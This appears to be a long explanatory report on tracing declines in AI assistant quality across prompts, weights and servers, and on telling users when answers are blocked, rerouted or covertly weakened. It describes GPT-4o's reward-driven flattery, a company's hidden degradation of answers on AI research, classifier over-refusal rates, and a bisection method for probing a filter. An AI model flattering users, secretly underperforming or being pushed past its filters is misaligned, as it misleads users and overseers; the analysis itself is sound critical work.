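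On April 16, alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Engineers investigating the complaints then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

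| Dates in 2026 | Change in force | Users likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 26 | Medium effort by default | Those who hadn't chosen an effort level |
| March 26 to April 7 | Medium effort and the deletion bug | The same people, plus anyone who resumed a session after an hour's break |
| April 7 to 10 | Deletion bug | Anyone who resumed a session after an hour's break |
| April 10 to 16 | None | Nobody |
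| April 16 to 20 | Length limit | Anyone using the affected models |

A user who always sets the effort to high and never leaves a session idle notices no change until April 16. For a colleague who uses the default effort and leaves sessions idle, Claude gets worse on March 4 and again on March 26, improves in two steps in early April, and gets worse again on April 16. If both post on a forum along with thousands of others, the complaints look like a general decline with no clear beginning. A graph of average satisfaction would also blur the three changes. Splitting the complaints by effort setting and by whether the session had sat idle would have separated the changes much sooner. Users had also found the symptoms in their own audits, including one of 6,852 session files reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

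Internal testing failed in a different way each time. Tests of medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile, but its users disagreed. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It only appeared in sessions that had sat idle, so a test that started a fresh session could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The length limit showed no sign of harm in several weeks of testing, but the set of evaluations was too narrow.

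Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to continue the line-by-line ablations, and to have more of its staff use the public build. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends that a company keep a fixed set of tests and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or the document search changes. These tests help, but they don't remove all doubt. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit had improved the product, and Cat Wu of Anthropic replied, "We don't have complete confidence". A designated owner must now approve any edit to that prompt.

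Replaying a session can show that deleting old reasoning caused the problem, but not why someone approved the deletion. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted the reasoning to save money and was using shorter waits as an excuse.

### How many tasks a test needs

Anthropic's report omits the number of tasks in the evaluation that showed the 3 percent drop, and that number strongly affects how easily such a drop can be distinguished from chance. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of one kind of coding task, and engineers want to detect a fall to 67 percent. If each configuration attempts *n* tasks and *p* is the success rate, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*) from chance alone.

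For a result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For a real fall to pass that test 80 percent of the time, its true size, *δ*, has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So *δ* must be about 2.8 standard errors, and rearranging gives

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1−*p*)/*δ*²

where the 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) call the general form of this a widely adopted rule of thumb. With *p* = 0.70 and *δ* = 0.03, it gives 16 × 0.21/0.0009, or about 3,700 tasks for each configuration and 7,500 runs in all. The version in Cook's *Binary outcome sample size calculator* uses the average of the two rates, 68.5 percent, and comes out nearer 3,800. If "3 percent" means three percent of the original score, a fall from 70 to 67.9, the requirement roughly doubles to 7,600.

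The formula assumes that the two configurations attempt separate sets of independent tasks, equal in size, with one attempt per task, and that the engineers decided beforehand how large a drop they wanted to detect. It does not correct for checking many evaluations. An engineer who checks 20 unrelated evaluations when nothing has changed has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference.

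Engineers usually need far fewer tasks if they run both configurations on the same ones. Tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison, leaving only those whose result flips. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, checks whether flips from success to failure outnumber flips the other way by more than chance would explain. The number of tasks needed becomes roughly 8*d*/*δ*², where *d* is the share that flip. If 9 percent of tasks go from success to failure and 6 percent go the other way, the score falls by three points (*δ* = 0.03) and *d* is 0.15, so about 1,300 tasks are enough. But if success under one configuration were unrelated to success under the other, 43 percent of tasks would flip and pairing would not reduce the number needed.

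The flips are also worth reading individually, because an average can hide a loss that affects a particular user's task. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) points out that an average can stay almost level while a system gains some abilities and loses others.

Repeating each task and averaging the results reduces the noise further. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. However, ten attempts at each of 370 tasks don't count as 3,700 independent observations, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, warns that correct error bars can be more than three times as wide as the ones people usually report.

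The 3 percent drop Anthropic reported on one evaluation could be due to chance. Jarmak cites a study of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The drop appeared with both models, which makes chance less likely, although both presumably attempted the same tasks. Removing a line from a prompt is so easy that Anthropic was right not to wait for better evidence. Still, the evidence against the length limit is weaker than the evidence against the deletion bug, where engineers could point to the faulty code.

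### When two layers are jointly responsible

According to Anthropic's summary of the April faults, the length limit caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Changes to different layers can also combine to cause harm. Suppose engineers test the old and new prompts with both the old and new weights and get these success rates, which are invented for illustration.

| | Old weights | New weights |
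|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 70% | 72% |
| **New prompt** | 71% | 67% |

Applied separately to the old system, the new prompt raises the score by one point and the new weights raise it by two. Teams that test their own layer against the old system will approve both changes and expect about 73 percent, but the combination scores 67. The new weights raise the score by two points under the old prompt but lower it by four under the new one. The six-point difference between those effects is the interaction.

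After the release, each team can run an experiment and use the result to blame the other. Restoring the old prompt recovers five points, and restoring the old weights recovers four, even though the total fall was only three. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the blame by averaging each layer's effect over the two possible orders of change. It assigns two points to the prompt and one to the weights, which add up to the total fall, but this division is only a convention. It is more accurate to say that the new prompt doesn't suit the new weights.

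Measuring an interaction takes many runs, because the estimate combines the noise of four scores. Detecting this one takes about 1,900 separate tasks in each of the four cells. An interaction of three points would take about 7,500 in each, or 30,000 runs in total. Six layers with two versions each give 64 possible configurations, so engineers will usually test only the pairs that changed recently.

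Real differences can be as large as the invented ones. The tests in *CASPER* (2026) included two model upgrades and two prompt revisions to a coding agent. The model upgrades raised the agent's success rate by 5.4 and 7 points. One prompt revision, mostly to the instructions for submitting finished work, cut the rate from 56.4 to 50.6 percent, and the other raised it from 37.8 to 62.4 percent.

Some studies have also measured how prompts and weights interact. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of six model families on judging whether documents answered search queries. In nearly all the families, a new version lost more of its predecessor's correct judgments under a detailed scoring rubric than under a simple prompt. The researchers suspect that a small shift in the weights can change the model's answer at one step of the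 rubric and so reverse its final judgment. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested 360 configurations of code-writing models and found that more detailed system prompts could help or hurt, depending on the rest of the setup. In line with this, Anthropic shortened the Claude Code prompt by 80 percent for its newest models but kept the full text for older ones.

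### Faults that no one chose

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude worse, and swapping prompts and weights would not have found any of them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in its worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another, a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips, corrupted the output of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for several days and of Sonnet 4 for about a week. The third, a compiler error in the step that shortlists the most likely next tokens, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

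An engineer who replayed a bad request from that month might have reached a healthy server, received a good answer, and attributed the complaint to chance. The log therefore has to include the server and chip that handled the request. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed among them. Users speculated that the company was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. They were right that quality had declined, but Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand.

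A fault that affects few requests can still reach many people. If a server error affects one message in a hundred at random, someone who sends 50 messages has a 39 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Such a fault can also last a long time before anyone finds it. On September 9, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, that one fault in Sonnet 4 had lasted from August 5 to September 4, with a greater effect from August 29.

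The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the search. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), a blog note on the company's report, quotes its explanation that internal controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Replay depends on saved requests, so protecting privacy this way makes it harder. But the company could still keep a log of layer versions, since that log needn't contain any of the conversation.

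### Habits learned in training

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came from its weights. OpenAI's post-training includes reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with a set of reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes reward agreement. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

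OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment is that each "may have played a part" once they were combined. The return to the old weights is good evidence that the update as a whole was responsible. Measuring how much each change contributed would require retraining the model without that change, and OpenAI doesn't report having done so. OpenAI also noticed that users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, so the harness may have amplified a habit that came from training.

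Before release, the combined model's evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, though user approval is a poor way to detect flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI said in its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

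OpenAI took longer to explain why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, when mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.4, engineers found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Those users received 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as other users.

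The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which made it a plausible cause of the creature words. The engineers also looked at the training. They compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words and found that a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature versions higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined. They then tracked the habit during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

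Training had created the habit of mentioning goblins, and the Nerdy prompt brought it out. The habit also spread beyond that prompt, probably in part because OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as later training examples, which created a feedback loop. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt.

### Repairing a different layer

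OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before engineers found the cause, so for Codex they added a prompt instruction telling the model to avoid goblins. The instruction countered the behavior without changing the weights that caused it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the goblin lines from Codex's instructions, so any user can compare the model's behavior with and without them.

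OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o also began with a prompt edit, which softened the flattery. OpenAI made the edit on Sunday night, two days after it finished releasing the update, and then took about 24 hours to restore the old weights. Even if the prompt edit had worked perfectly, it wouldn't have shown that the prompt was at fault. Companies often repair the layer they can change fastest, so where they make a fix is weak evidence of where the problem began. OpenAI also admitted that it had communicated poorly about the update and promised fuller release notes.

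A fix to Codex's prompt doesn't help developers who use GPT-5.5 through the API with their own instructions. If OpenAI told them only that it had fixed the goblin problem, they might waste time looking for a fault in their own software.

A fix can also cause a new problem. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic noticed that the new model tended to be wordy. The company tried to curb this through training, product changes and the prompt. The line it added to the prompt was the length limit that it had to remove four days later.

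## Telling the user when an answer has been blocked, rerouted or weakened

A blocked or rerouted request is much easier to explain than the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, which took Anthropic more than a week to find. The company's own software makes the decision to block or reroute, so it can report that decision in the same reply. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic told users about these decisions for some topics and deliberately hid them for another.

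### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers screened for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model (distillation). When one of them flagged a request, the app sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic expected the classifiers to flag some legitimate science and security work. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

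Anthropic did not notify users when it weakened Claude Fable's answers about building frontier AI. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from the model's 319-page system card. The passage covers work such as pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)". A prompt modification could be a hidden instruction to keep to generalities. A steering vector or an adapter could make the model reason less well about the topic while still writing as fluently as before.

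Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Most users would never have encountered it, but users in those organizations could have encountered it often. If those organizations sent 1 percent of all traffic, for example, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to about 3 percent of their requests.

Anthropic's revised system card records that early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly at reasoning and show signs of apparent distress. The released version didn't increase those signs.

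In the same document, Anthropic explained that it wanted to limit this work because Claude might speed up rival developers, whose systems could be as dangerous as Anthropic's own and less well protected. It said it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical limit would also stop developers willing to break those terms.

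Anthropic separately explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement reproduced in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, so the company would be able to release the model sooner and would interfere with very few harmless requests.

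Protests began within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even though they seemed oversensitive. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a downgrade for AI research, as it had for the other topics. The inconsistency made him suspect that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

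Goldman (2026) collected other objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about the policy's effect on AI research into cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

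Howard and Neyshabur objected mainly to the limit itself, and a notice wouldn't have satisfied them. Neyshabur's fear was probably exaggerated, since the card's examples all concerned building large language models. But a cancer researcher who got a poor answer from Fable would have had no way to check whether the limit was the reason.

On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as with biology requests, and API refusals would include a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. It kept the limit, although Willison would have preferred its removal. Two days later, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone until July 1, so most users can't have seen the new notice before July.

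The system card has an unusually thorough list of changes dated June 11. In it, Anthropic states that the earlier version described a different safeguard and that the company has rewritten that section. The list also includes a deleted footnote about the alignment of models under the old safeguard, and the removal of the word "further" from a passage that had set this safeguard apart from the others. But neither the list nor the rewritten section repeats the three methods or the traffic estimate. The old safeguard now appears as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" in a chapter on the model's welfare, and anyone who wants the original wording has to find a copy such as Willison's.

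Some news coverage blamed the wrong layer. The original card disclosed the safeguard and ruled out a switch to another model, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation didn't disclose this. Readers of that article who checked which model had answered them would have seen "Fable 5" and wrongly concluded that their answers were unaffected.

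### A notice that the evaluators missed

Even the visible fallbacks confused professional model testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when evaluators ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, the harness logged each switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event but left the answer text unmarked. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had written each answer. An on-screen notice helps someone watching, but in a benchmark run the answers go straight to a scoring program.

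Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, while Anthropic's figure was under 5 percent of sessions. Both can be right, because Anthropic's figure averages over all uses of Fable, including ordinary office work and programming, whereas several of the tests in the index contain a lot of advanced science. Neither figure measures how often Opus would answer a toxicologist's questions.

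Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the firm ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. It did the same for the next version in September, this time with Opus 5 as a second fallback (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

| Test | Model requested | Score with fallback answers | Score with fallbacks counted as failures |
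|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

The stricter count hardly changed the overall index, but it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. It also implies that about 40 percent of the correct answers behind the higher score came from Opus 4.8. A chemist who chose Fable because of that score would have been judging it partly on Opus 4.8's answers.

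The first column of scores is a fair guide for customers who have switched on fallback, and the second for those who haven't. Neither measures how well Fable itself would do on the blocked questions, because it never got to answer them. The evaluators could calculate both columns because the system recorded every switch. The hidden safeguard would have left no record for them to find. If some test questions had triggered it, Fable's score would have fallen, and the evaluators would have reported that Fable was bad at that kind of work.

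### Rerouting in ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025, over a system meant to help the users it rerouted. In a blog post on September 2, the company announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, subscribers who had picked GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model, and many were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on X that OpenAI was testing the system, that it switched models for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In October, OpenAI announced that sensitive parts of conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant, though users would still have to ask which model was active.

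OpenAI announced its rerouting before it began, in a more prominent place than the middle of a system card. In the conversation itself, though, users had to ask which model was answering. People only ask if they already suspect a switch, and those who are upset may be less likely than most to investigate. The model's answer is also only reliable if the harness supplies the model's name to it.

OpenAI had a reason to be tactful that Anthropic lacked. Someone who has just written about a death in the family may not want to read that a classifier has found signs of distress. But the app could label the reply with the model's name and link to an explanation for users who notice the change in voice.

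### What a notice should include

A useful notice identifies which layer acted, because the remedy depends on it. Anthropic's documentation is slightly confusing for developers on this point. Its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals share a stop reason and that the category field identifies the classifier, but another Anthropic page describes the model's own refusals as ordinary text.

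The category also doesn't show whether the input classifier or the output classifier acted. The biology software company LatchBio had to guess from the timing. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, most refusals on biosecurity tests came almost instantly, which suggested that the input classifier had acted. LatchBio also found that refusal rates depended heavily on the harness. On one test of biological data analysis, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8 percent in Claude Code. A developer who saw only the word "bio" would have little reason to suspect that the harness made a difference.

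Naming the category of filter that was triggered can help users find the cause of a false positive. If a question about a tax return triggers a biology filter, for example, the cause is probably an attached file or something in memory. Naming the file would help even more. It would also show an attacker which file to change, but an attacker could find this out anyway by removing the files one at a time.

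The notice should name the substitute model and say how long the switch will last. Users need the name to judge how much to rely on the answer, and unless told, they may not realize that the substitute will also handle their next question. The name also helps them understand their bill. Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the substitute's rate, and at launch Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models. Under the hidden safeguard, customers would presumably have paid Fable's full price for deliberately weakened answers.

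Users also need a way to object. Anthropic doesn't promise a decision on individual requests that people report with its feedback button. That is tolerable when rewording solves the problem, but less so when the problem is the account. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that Anthropic is using "account trust signals" to reduce false positives, so two people might send the same words and get answers from different models. If the signals count against someone by mistake, rewording won't correct them, and only human review is likely to help.

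The same Anthropic page describes all fallbacks as "transparent", meaning the app shows a notice and labels the reply. This is a reasonable standard for Anthropic's own apps. But many people use Claude through other companies' products, where the notice reaches only the developer, who may not pass it on.

### Two notices for the same event

The pharmacology student who asked Fable 5.2 about pufferfish poison can serve as an example. Suppose a classifier flags her question and Opus 5 answers it. A poor notice might read:

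> To give you the best and safest experience, we may sometimes adjust how Claude responds. Learn more.

This would be just as true on a day when nothing had happened. The student can't tell whether it applies to the answer in front of her, or whether "adjust" means that the company blocked something, changed the model or weakened the answer. A better notice might read:

> Claude Opus 5 answered this message instead of Fable 5.2. An automatic filter flagged your question as biology that could have dangerous uses. It sometimes flags harmless questions, including coursework. Opus 5 will answer the rest of this chat unless you switch back to Fable 5.2. You can also edit your question or report a mistake.

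The second notice is longer, but a student in a hurry can stop after the first sentence. The notice says that a filter made the decision, so she won't conclude that Fable is bad at pharmacology, and it mentions coursework so she won't feel accused. It leaves out her score, the threshold and the words that triggered the filter because she doesn't need them to decide what to do next.

A developer's program needs fixed codes rather than sentences. Besides the refusal category and the name of the substitute model, Anthropic's API returns a list of every attempt and its cost. It also returns a plain-English explanation, but Anthropic advises developers only to display this text and not to write programs that depend on its wording, which may change. UK AISI's testing tool Inspect stores the category in a separate field, so evaluators can sort refusals by topic without reading them.

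Two more fields would help developers trace the cause. One would show whether the trigger was in the user's message, a file or the model's own output. The other would give the classifier's version, so developers could tell when the filter had changed but their prompts hadn't. The version would also show attackers when to try again, but Anthropic already announces its major classifier updates.

### Long tasks and too many notices

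A label on a reply works well when one model wrote all of it, but agents often work for hours, and the model can be switched partway through. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one. Labeling those attempts as the work of either model alone would be misleading. Fable scored 84.3 percent overall, compared with 88 percent for Mythos 5, which has the same weights, and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8 alone.

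Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had the same problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6 percent of those in which the safeguards switched to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the switch hurt performance, but it does suggest that someone reviewing an agent's work should know which parts to check more carefully. A short summary at the end could show, for instance, that Fable 5 did steps 1 to 41 and Opus 4.8 did steps 42 to 60, and list the files each had changed.

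Developers can also record the switch incorrectly. If a classifier stops a streamed API answer partway, the opening message will already have included the requested model's name, and an app that reads the name only from that message will attribute the whole answer to Fable. The fallback setting also doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool, so when an agent delegates work to other agents, one of them may get a refusal that the main agent never mentions in its report.

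People stop reading notices that appear too often. If each of an agent's 200 requests has an independent 1 percent chance of being flagged, the user has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one notice and gets two on average. Keeping the conversation on the second model after the first flag, as Anthropic's apps do, reduces the number of notices, but the weaker model then handles more of the requests. A sensible compromise is to interrupt the user once, keep the current model's name visible, and list any later switches in the summary. Switches that could affect money, health or irreversible actions warrant an interruption every time.

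The best way to reduce notices is to flag fewer harmless requests. In August, after Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in its tests. At that rate, a user who had been seeing 20 biology notices a month would see about three.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic was right that people can probe visible safeguards. Suppose one sentence in a 64-sentence prompt triggers a classifier and the attacker can see every flag. The attacker can find the sentence in six attempts by testing half of the remaining text each time. If the system secretly weakens its answers instead, the attacker has to judge from their quality whether the classifier was triggered. If the weakening reduces the success rate on some task from 80 to 60 percent, detecting it takes about 84 runs for each version of the prompt, by the rule of thumb for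 sample sizes (16 × 0.21/0.04). Six comparisons of two versions each would take about 1,000 runs.

The cost of 1,000 runs would put off a hobbyist, but the safeguard was aimed mainly at companies that can afford to train a frontier model, and they could easily pay it. Secrecy would have worked better against a graduate student with a small budget whose harmless script had triggered the classifier.

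Visible safeguards have drawbacks. After Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. A hidden safeguard might have avoided some of these false positives. But nobody can report a false positive they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of the main ways it finds such errors, and outsiders couldn't have tested its claim that there were very few.

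The argument about probing is also stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Announcing that a safeguard exists reveals little, and Anthropic did so in June while hiding each use of it. Telling a user that the safeguard affected a particular reply reveals one yes-or-no answer about how the classifier works. The detection rule, including the threshold and the training examples, would help attackers much more, and ordinary users don't need it. In its August post on biology, Anthropic named topics that it still blocks, described how it had retrained the classifier, and admitted that it deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. It did this without publishing the classifier's rules.

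Anthropic's treatment of biology also makes the June secrecy hard to defend. The company believes misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic, yet it tells users about every biology fallback and advises them to edit the message and try again. It was less certain about the danger of helping rival AI developers. If it needed more time to build a precise visible classifier for AI development, it could have started with a broad one, as it did in biology, or released the model later.

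A better argument for secrecy is that an attacker who sees a refusal may move to another account or another company's model, while one who gets plausible but useless answers may waste weeks on them. Police and computer security teams use decoys in a similar way. But a classifier will sometimes send the decoy to an honest user, who may act on it. Bad advice about training infrastructure would waste money, and bad advice about a poison could injure someone. A company can close an account if it is confident that the account belongs to an attacker, and it shouldn't give deliberately worse answers to anyone it is less sure about.

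A company might also want to protect trade secrets, such as how it builds its classifiers or steering vectors. This justifies keeping the code and vectors private, but it is a poor reason to hide that a filter acted, since a competitor could learn that from any visible refusal.

### A pledge and a "system spec"

Users get a notice only if the company chooses to send one, and the research group Forethought worries about companies that wouldn't. AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave and train the models to match. Claude's constitution, for example, tells Claude to help as well as it can or make clear that it isn't doing so, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response" (sandbagging means deliberately underperforming). The June safeguard changed the model's behavior at serving time without changing that training. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*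 concludes that documents about model behavior guarantee little unless they also cover the software around the model.

A customer gets the same weakened answer whether Claude or Anthropic is holding back, though Anthropic could reply that the constitution is about Claude's own choices, and that in June the company was holding back the answers, not Claude.

Forethought is more concerned that a company could use the same methods to make its model less honest on a sensitive question or less impartial about a government. The company could limit the change to members of one political party or to a single person, and could withdraw it quickly. Governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech could press AI companies to make such changes.

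Forethought proposes that companies pledge to prominently disclose any intervention that degrades or alters answers under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation could reasonably blow the whistle. Companies would also either apply their existing model documents to the whole deployed system or write a "system spec" describing how that system should behave. Forethought expects third-party verification to eventually replace these voluntary measures.

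The prominence requirement is essential because without it, Anthropic's June safeguard would have complied with the pledge, since the system card disclosed it. But Forethought doesn't define prominence, except to say that a previously unknown section of a model card isn't enough. A simpler test would be whether the affected reply carries a notice.

Taken literally, the pledge would also cover too much. A harness alters answers under certain conditions whenever it adds a saved memory, a crisis hotline number or a reminder about a long conversation. Companies also run experiments on small groups of users, and a notice for each of these changes would annoy users. The pledge would be more practical if it required individual notices only when the system withholds help, weakens an answer, replaces the chosen model or favors one side of a dispute, and allowed a general description for the rest.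 Companies might also need an exception for a few days while they fix a dangerous vulnerability, as long as they publish the details afterwards.

The main weakness of such a pledge is enforcement, and Forethought concedes that the protection would be "rather weak". Only a handful of employees might work on a steering vector for one narrow topic, and if none of them objects, nobody else will find out. A pledge also couldn't override a lawful secret order from a government. It would be more useful against informal pressure, because an official who asks for a quiet favor would be asking the company to break a public promise, and more employees would recognize the request as improper.

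A system spec would also be difficult in practice, because different companies often control different layers. Anthropic can make promises about its own classifiers, but it can't promise that a bank's chatbot built on Claude will tell customers when the bank's filter has removed a paragraph. Each company would have to describe the layers it controls, and the company that owns the app would have to combine those descriptions into something its users could read.

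The pledge covers only changes made at serving time, so a company could keep the pledge and still weaken the model during training, as Anthropic openly did with some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills. A notice on each reply would be little use for a limit like that, because no particular request triggers it. Users can learn about the limit only if the company publishes what it changed.

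## Keeping a public record of changes

Anthropic announced the limit on Fable 5.2's research skills in its launch post. Companies record other changes in release notes, published prompts or system cards that run to hundreds of pages, and they don't record some changes at all. A user who wants to know why a system's answers changed on a particular day may have to search six kinds of document, each covering only some of the layers.

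| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | That something changed, roughly when, and on which plans | The layer and the size of the effect |
| Published system prompts | The exact wording and, if the versions have dates, what the company added or removed | Text that the harness adds, and how the model responds to the wording |
| Dated model versions | Whether the weights are the same as last month's | Every other layer |
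| System cards | Test results and safeguards at launch | Most changes after launch |
| Behavior specifications | How the company wants the model to behave | Whether it does, and when training caught up with the text |
| Incident reports | The cause, dates and repair of one failure | Failures that the company missed or kept quiet about |

A published prompt is much more useful for tracing a change in behavior when its revisions are dated. On November 19, 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 telling Claude that it needn't apologize to people who insult it, according to Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Both models were already in use, so a user who noticed Claude apologizing less that week could have looked up the likely cause.

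A model's weights can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave developers an improved GPT-4o in March 2025 as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that refers to whichever version is newest. Developers who were already using that name got the new model automatically, and OpenAI planned to offer a dated version some weeks later. Comparing versions also requires access to the old one. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a May 2025 update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that was better at writing code but, according to some early testers, worse at other tasks. Nobody outside a company can rerun a comparison like this once the company withdraws the old version.

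### Three incidents with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. People on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so its failures are unusually easy to see.

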